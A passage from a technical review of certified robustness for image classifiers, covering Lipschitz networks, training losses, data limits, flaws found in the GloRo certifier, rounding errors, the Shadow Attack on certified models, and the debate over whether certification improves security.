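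Accuracy can still conflict with the *average* radius. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) proves that the 1-Lipschitz classifier with the highest average certified radius can have an error arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the classes do not overlap. This average counts the radii of misclassified inputs as negative. For the ten points, the distance to the nearest of the three boundaries gives an average of 0.5. The score x − 1.5 gives the highest possible average, 0.7, but misclassifies four points.

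### What the loss decides

Béthune and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz limit does not itself make classifiers less accurate, contrary to common belief. Dividing the scores of any network with Lipschitz constant L by L gives a network with constant 1. The class with the highest score stays the same for every input, so accuracy and input margins are unchanged.

They also proved that 1-Lipschitz functions can reproduce essentially any decision boundary between two classes. The function that does this is the distance to the boundary, negated on one side. Its value never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance, however intricate the boundary is. If the classes are any distance apart, some 1-Lipschitz network can classify them without error. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels until it fitted 99.96% of them.

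This argument concerns only which boundaries are possible. Rescaling an ordinary network leaves its certified radii as tiny as before.

The loss determines which of the possible boundaries training favours. Béthune and colleagues multiply the scores by a number τ before computing cross-entropy, which has the same effect as dividing them by a temperature of 1/τ. For a two-class network whose single score has margin m, the loss is

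log(1 + e^(−τm))

and its pull, the fall in loss per unit of extra margin, is τ/(1 + e^(τm)). At τ = 1, a misclassified picture with m = −0.1 has a pull of 0.52 and a safely classified one with m = 1 has a pull of 0.27. Training therefore spends much of its effort on pictures that are already right. At τ = 20 the pulls are 17.6 and about 0.00000004, so nearly all the effort goes into correcting mistakes.

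As τ approaches zero, every image influences training equally and training maximises the average radius, which lowers accuracy. Béthune and colleagues partly blame the default of τ = 1 for the poor reputation of Lipschitz networks. With a better setting, a small Lipschitz network with 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Changing τ or the target margin of a hinge loss moved the networks along a trade-off front between clean and robust accuracy.

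Prach and Lampert showed how much the loss alone can change a network. They divided the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t before applying cross-entropy with an offset. With two classes, scores of 0.02 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.01. If t = 0, the gap of 0.02 becomes 2 after division, so tiny margins give as low a loss as large ones. If t = 0.1, the gap becomes only 0.18, so the network needs larger margins to reach a low loss.

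On CIFAR-10, the same 1-Lipschitz architecture reached 93.2% clean accuracy with t = 0, but its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 was 0.0%. With t = 0.1, clean accuracy fell to 76.8% and certified accuracy rose to 61.7%. No value of t gave good results on both. The constraint on the layers does not explain the lower clean accuracy with t = 0.1, because the same architecture generalises well to clean images with t = 0.

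### Loose bounds

Interval-based training has another handicap, because it has to restrict the weights to limit how loose its bounds become. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1, the rectangle of inputs and outputs that IBP allows has four times the area of the triangle used in convex relaxation.

Mao and colleagues compared how tight the interval bounds were across methods. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with lower tightness, and so less restricted weights, consistently had higher certified accuracy. This suggests that loose bounds cause much of the loss at 2/255. At the larger radii the relation was unclear, and networks of similar tightness could differ widely in certified accuracy. Certified training on CIFAR-10 also did not keep more units active at the larger radius, although adversarial training did.

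At a perturbation radius of 8/255, there is little gap between the trained MTL-IBP network's accuracy under attack and its provable accuracy. Training for provable bounds lowers the network's clean accuracy instead, because it has already excluded weights that would have been hard to verify.

Some of the difficulty seems to come from particular images. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, six certified methods all failed to certify the same 452 of 10,000 test digits. If their failures had been independent, about zero digits would be expected to fail under all six. All six methods use interval bounds, so a weakness of those bounds could explain part of the overlap.

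### Too little data

Prach and Lampert argue that data is the main obstacle, because a robust classifier may exist and still be impossible to learn from the available examples. Their proof uses inputs with d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of these values. The last coordinate is a tiny number with the same sign as the label.

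An ordinary classifier can read the label from the last coordinate and always be right. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to use the rule to compute the label from the other coordinates. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 coordinates, and those other than the last have about 4.2 million possible combinations. The training data cover at most 1.2% of these and give no information about the rest, because the rule is arbitrary. No learning method can average more than about 50.6% robust accuracy over all possible rules, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

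CIFAR-10 partly resembles this construction. Prach and Lampert split its pictures into 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. The last 2,560 directions contain 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network given only these directions classified 85% of test pictures correctly. A 1-Lipschitz network given the same directions certified 9% of the *training* pictures, because an attacker can easily overwhelm such small signals.

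But those directions aren't necessary for high accuracy. Using only the first 512 directions, the ordinary network reached 91% accuracy and the 1-Lipschitz network certified 61% of test pictures, compared with 94% and 62% using the full pictures. The faint signals make ordinary learning easier, but their absence does not by itself explain the 30-point gap between the two networks.

For more direct evidence, Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, keeping the number of training steps the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five points. Training longer on the same images helped much less, and the benefit shrank as training continued.

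The gain of five points per doubling of the training data probably does not continue up to 90% certified accuracy. If it did, getting there from 62% would take about 2.4 million pictures, almost fifty times as many as CIFAR-10 has for training. LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network, rose from 69.8% to 78.1% with a million generated pictures, a gain of about 8 points instead of the 22 or so expected at that rate. The generated pictures may be less useful than real ones. They also contain information from outside CIFAR-10, since the researchers filtered them with a model trained on 940 million images.

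Adding generated images to the training data of a LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 6.0 points, and certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 11.6 points. More data can thus improve both clean and certified accuracy, which adjusting the loss rarely does.

### Network size

Network size does not seem to be the main problem on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, and it certified almost every training image at an ℓ2 radius of 1 but did far worse on test images. The network had enough capacity to fit the 50,000 training images, though a much larger data set might need a larger network.

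Hu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Without generated training images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255. With them, enlarging it from 256 to 512 million parameters raised all four accuracy figures.

Model size matters more on ImageNet, which has over a million training images. On 400 of its classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers beyond 64 did not raise certified accuracy further.

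Extra training data can substitute for much of that size. Training with generated images raised the certified accuracy of BRONet, which has 86 million parameters, from 37.6% to 40.7% on the full ImageNet at 36/255. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 41.2% without generated images, and Hu and colleagues did not report an ImageNet network of that size trained with them.

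## Checking a certified network: attacks, numerical errors and limits of the guarantee

The programs that produce certificates can have faults, and attacks can expose them. If an attack succeeds inside a certified radius, the certificate is false. On inputs without a certificate, attacks help to separate real weaknesses of the network from cases where it may be robust but the proof failed to show it. Even a true certificate covers only some changes to the input, and it doesn't show that the network's answer is correct.

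### Attacked accuracy of certified networks

Mao and colleagues attacked every network in their benchmark, using AutoAttack on the adversarially trained ones. On the certified networks, they combined PGD with the counterexample search in their verifier, MN-BaB, which was slightly stronger than AutoAttack there. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ perturbations. EDAC is a 2023 form of adversarial training meant to make robustness carry over better to new images.

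| Training | Attacked, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 72.4% | about 0% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| EDAC | 72.4% | about 0% | 42.5% | about 0% |
| IBP | 56.1% | 56.0% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 65.6% | 63.6% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 67.7% | 64.4% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

For MTL-IBP at 2/255, accuracy under attack exceeds certified accuracy by 3.3 points, or 328 of the 10,000 test pictures. The network classifies these pictures correctly, and the attack found no adversarial example for them, but the verifier could not prove that none exists. With plain IBP, only 11 pictures are undecided at this radius. A better verifier could therefore raise the IBP network's certified accuracy by at most 0.11 points, because the network misclassifies all the other uncertified pictures, either with or without an attack.

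The adversarially trained networks have higher clean accuracy and, in most cases, higher attacked accuracy. At 2/255, PGD training leads MTL-IBP by 4.7 points in attacked accuracy. At 8/255, EDAC leads it by 6.5 points in attacked accuracy and 24.7 in clean accuracy. For MTL-IBP to be more robust, AutoAttack would have to miss successful changes on at least 4.7% of the pictures in the first case and 6.5% in the second. That is possible but would be surprising, because several adversarially trained networks lost only 3 to 5 points when AutoAttack replaced the much weaker attacks used in their original papers.

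Adversarial training is therefore the better choice for getting as many correct answers as possible under attack. A certified network is better when each answer needs its own guarantee, for example in a system that passes every uncertified picture to a person. With an adversarially trained network, that person would have to look at nearly every picture.

The largest adversarially trained networks are much further ahead. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about twice that of MTL-IBP, after training on 300 million generated pictures with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Brau and colleagues still gave this as the state of the art in 2026. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law predicts a ceiling of about 90%, but reaching it would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

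### An underestimated Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz certificate divides the output margin by the network's Lipschitz constant, so underestimating the constant makes the certified radius too large. Many programs estimate the constant of a linear layer with the power method. It starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv, where M is the weight matrix, and returns ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. Each multiplication turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. But M stretches no vector by more than its largest singular value, so the estimate approaches that value from below.

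Suppose a layer doubles its first input and leaves the second unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. Let the scores of the two classes be h/√2 and −h/√2, where h is the layer's first output. The step from h to the scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1. At the input (1, 0), h is 2 and the output margin is 2.83. The predicted class changes when the first input reaches zero, so the input margin is exactly 1. With the correct Lipschitz constant for the layer, the certified radius is 2.83/(√2 × 2), which is also 1.

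The table shows the results of starting the power method from v = (0.1, 1) and stopping early. It also shows results for Gram iteration, a method Delattre and colleagues proposed in 2023 that approaches the constant from above.

| Steps | Power method: constant | Power method: radius | Gram iteration: constant | Gram iteration: radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.015 | 1.97 | 2.236 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 1.189 | 1.68 | 2.031 | 0.985 |
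| 2 | 1.777 | 1.13 | 2.001 | 0.9995 |
| 3 | 1.982 | 1.01 | just above 2 | just below 1 |

Every radius from the power method is too large, because a change of just over 1 alters the answer. More steps shrink the error but never remove it. If v started at (0, 1), exactly at right angles to the direction of greatest stretch, the estimate would stay at 1 however many steps were run.

Gram iteration replaces the matrix M with MᵀM at each step, which squares its singular values. Here the values 2 and 1 become 4 and 1, then 16 and 1. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the largest singular value. After one step it is √17, or about 4.12, and taking a square root to undo the squaring gives 2.03, slightly above the true value of 2. Because the estimate is never too low, stopping early makes the certificate smaller than necessary but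 never false.

A slight underestimate does little harm during training, but the final certificate needs a bound from above.

### Faults in the GloRo code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make the published GloRo program issue false certificates. GloRo, the method that adds an extra class meaning "not certified", had a sound proof, but the program did not match the proof.

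The first fault was in the power method. After each multiplication, the program should have scaled the vector back to length 1, but to avoid dividing by zero, it divided by the vector's length plus 10⁻⁹. This is harmless unless the weights are very small. Tobler and colleagues give the example of a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, which is also its Lipschitz constant. Multiplying a vector of length 1 by the square of this weight leaves a length of 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹ then gives a length of 0.09 instead of 1, and the vector keeps shrinking in later rounds. The program estimated the constant as 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, so its radii were about 6% too large.

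A dishonest supplier of a network can make the error far larger. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% clean accuracy and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This change doesn't alter the scores a ReLU network computes, so the network was exactly as fragile as before. But the program used the power method on every layer except the last, and its estimate for the shrunken layer became far too small. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified pictures, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

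The same trick is an easy way to test other certifiers. If halving one layer and doubling the next noticeably enlarges the certified radii, something is wrong with the certifier.

The second fault was in how the program handled ties. To score the extra class, it had to leave out the winning class and find its closest rival, but it left out every class tied for the highest score. If all the scores were equal, no rival remained, and the program certified the answer at every radius, even though such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs with all-zero scores for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

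The third fault came from rounding. When the weights were about 10⁻³⁸, 32-bit arithmetic rounded their squares to zero, so the program computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and again certified every answer at every radius.

### Rounding errors

Rounding can also produce false certificates even when the network is ordinary and the code follows the proof. Suppose a linear classifier has weights (1, 1) and an output margin of 1 at some input. The weight vector has length of about 1.41421, so the boundary is about 0.7071 away. A computer that keeps three digits would store the length as 1.41 and report a radius of 0.709. A change of length 0.708 straight toward the boundary would then alter the answer despite being inside the certified radius.

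Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, developed a search for such changes and found adversarial examples inside exact certificates for linear classifiers and inside a conservative radius from a prominent neural-network verifier. The attack succeeded less often when the true size of the change had to fall within the radius than when only its computed size did, but a correct certificate would have kept the success rate at zero in both cases.

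Their remedy is interval arithmetic with directed rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the example, the computer would round the length of the weights up to 1.42 and report a radius of 0.704, which is safe.

In 32-bit arithmetic, which has seven digits of precision, rounding usually makes a certificate false only in a very thin shell at the edge of the certified region, and an attacker gains little from this shell. But rounding can also invalidate a certificate completely, as it does for the tiny-weight network, so one has to bound the error rather than assume it is small.

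Low-precision training can also make a certificate overstate the radius it guarantees. LipNeXt's certificates assume that its matrices are exactly orthogonal, but Hu and colleagues approximate the updates and correct the matrices once per pass through the data. Brau and colleagues point out that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not only of the certification step. If each of 32 layers had a constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the network's constant could reach 1.033, and a certificate for 36/255 would then cover only 34.9/255. Applying Gram iteration to the trained matrices, with rounding errors controlled, would reveal any such excess.

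Smoothing certificates can also be false by chance. At the usual error rate of 0.1% per image, one should expect up to ten false certificates among 10,000.

### A certifier with verified code

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement for GloRo's certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. Once per network, the program uses Gram iteration to compute an upper limit L_ij on how fast the gap between each pair of scores, i and j, can change. For each input, it then checks that the winning score i exceeds every other score j by more than L_ij ε.

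The program calculates with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors but makes the numbers very long, so during Gram iteration it cuts them to 16 decimal places and adds a proved limit on the resulting error. It computes square roots with a method that never gives less than the true value. Dafny checked the whole argument except for a few standard facts about matrices, which Tobler and colleagues assumed.

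On networks trained with GloRo's method, the stricter calculation lowered certified accuracy by at most 0.22 percentage points compared with the original program. The verified program measured 95.40% on MNIST (ℓ2 radius 0.3), 79.54% on Fashion-MNIST (0.25) and 35.95% on CIFAR-10 (0.141, or 36/255). The faults therefore seem to matter mainly when somebody exploits them.

Attacks on the MNIST network indicate how loose its certificates are. The verified program certified 95.74% of the answers, right or wrong, while attacks failed to change 97.46%. Some looseness is unavoidable with this kind of bound. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) note that a Lipschitz bound allows for every change in the scores up to a certain size, even if no permitted change to the input can produce it.

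The program certifies an answer in about 8 milliseconds, but computing the limits for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks without constant terms, which do poorly on photographs. LipNeXt certifies more than twice as many CIFAR-10 pictures at the same radius, but its code is not verified. The proof also has a gap, because it describes a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the network in use rounds its scores.

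### Changes outside the norm or the radius

A correct certificate still covers only changes of a stated size in a stated norm. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, calculate how much it covers when the attacker uses another norm. For an input with d values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d. A typical ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.66/255, which is less than one step of brightness.

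Many realistic changes are far outside any radius that current methods can certify. Shifting a picture with a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some values by the full brightness range. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists physical attacks such as glasses that fool face recognition and patches that make a network misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A sticker that covers ten of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture and changes their values by half the brightness range is an ℓ2 change of 2.7, about nineteen times the radius 36/255.

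Certificates are possible for some of these changes. A rotation changes the pixels a lot but depends only on the angle, so several methods certify a range of angles rather than a range of pixel changes. Mangal and colleagues doubt that certificates can cover visual similarity in general, because nobody can formally define when two pictures look alike. A second network could judge the similarity, but an attacker could fool that network too.

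### Certified wrong answers

An attacker who may exceed the certified radius can also make a certified classifier certify a wrong answer, as Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed by altering pictures in *Breaking certified defenses*. Their Shadow Attack penalises shifts in average colour, sharp differences between neighbouring pixels and differences between the three colour channels, all of which make a change conspicuous. It does not limit the norm of the change. The result resembles smooth lightening and darkening. The paper claims that the pictures look natural and supports this with examples, but not with a test on viewers.

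The attack's loss depends on the type of certificate it has to obtain. Against randomised smoothing, the attack lowers the average cross-entropy for a chosen wrong class over 400 noisy copies of the input, so that the network assigns nearly all of them to that class. Against CROWN-IBP, it uses the interval bounds used to train the network. An attack optimised only for a wrong answer produced much weaker certificates.

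On smoothed classifiers, the average certified radii were:

| Pictures | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, altered | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, unaltered | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.04 |
| ImageNet, altered | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, a system that accepted only answers with large radii would favour the altered pictures. On ImageNet, it would favour the unaltered ones at the two higher noise levels. However, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes on ImageNet, to save time. SmoothAdv training did not solve the problem, because at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 it raised the average radius of unaltered pictures to 0.60, but altered ones still reached 0.65.

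The attack was also effective against CROWN-IBP. At 8/255, the eight larger networks certified a correct answer on 28.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures on average, and a wrong answer on 32.7% of altered ones. (At 2/255 the paper's text and table disagree, with about 15% in the text and about half in the table.)

All of these certificates are correct. Certified regions with different answers cannot overlap, so the distance between a picture and its altered version must be at least the sum of their radii. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this minimum distance is roughly 1.1 on average, which puts the altered version well outside the original's certified region.

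Wrong answers can have certificates without any attack. The figures that Tobler and colleagues report make it possible to count them:

| Data | Answers certified | Certified and correct | Share of certificates on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.40% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 79.54% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 35.95% | 22% |

A certificate is still some evidence that the answer is right. The CIFAR-10 network was correct on 78% of the pictures it certified but on about 40% of the others. This pattern holds for ordinary test pictures, but the Shadow Attack shows that an attacker can reverse it.

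### Whether certification improves security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certification may currently provide more "security theater" than security. Altered and genuine pictures can both have certificates, so a certificate does not show whether a picture has been altered. In their view, only the absence of a certificate is reliable, actionable information. They also fear that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other safeguards.

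Certificates can help an attacker. If the certified radius at the current picture is 0.5, no smaller change can alter the network's answer, so the attacker can skip that region and search farther out. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted users to see certificates. Hiding them protects a network only from attackers who lack its weights, since anyone who has the weights can compute the certificates.

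Mangal and colleagues, several of whom developed GloRo or LipNeXt, had defended certification two years earlier. Suppose an attacker can change a picture by at most ε, and the system accepts only answers certified at ε. The original is then within ε of the picture the system receives, so the certificate proves that the network gives both pictures the same answer. No method of attack can therefore change an answer that the system accepts, although the network may still have been wrong about the original.

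The two papers agree on the mathematics. Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee for an attacker who is known to stay within the radius, but they doubt that real attackers will. The Shadow Attack succeeds because it is not restricted to that radius.

If a system rejects every picture it cannot certify at radius ε, an attacker who moves a picture by at most ε can still cause rejections. Moving a picture by ε can reduce its certified radius by up to ε, so only pictures with a radius of at least 2ε are sure to remain certified. The largest LipNeXt network certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 36/255 and 68.6% at 72/255. With ε = 36/255, the attacker therefore cannot prevent correct answers on 68.6% of the pictures. On another 13.1%, the attacker may be able to force a rejection but not a wrong answer.

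Mangal and colleagues also proved that accuracy under any attack within the radius cannot fall below the certified accuracy. This result holds only if the permitted changes never alter the correct answer and the pictures in use resemble the test set. The measured certified accuracy also has a sampling error. With 10,000 test pictures, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, puts the true certified accuracy no more than 1.2 points below the measured one, with 95% confidence. The bound does not apply if researchers used the same test pictures to choose the network's settings, as they commonly do.

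Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the norm-bounded attacker is unrealistic, since real attackers rarely control every pixel value and rarely have to keep their changes so small. They still defend resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses, because a network that fails on invisible changes is unlikely to be safe against larger ones.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but they expect complacency to outweigh the benefit. They argue this mainly by analogy with differential privacy, where companies can advertise a formal privacy guarantee. They give no cases in which a certificate led somebody to drop another safeguard. Their objection is partly to how people describe certificates. Stating the norm and radius beside every certified answer, and that the answer may be wrong, would address that part.
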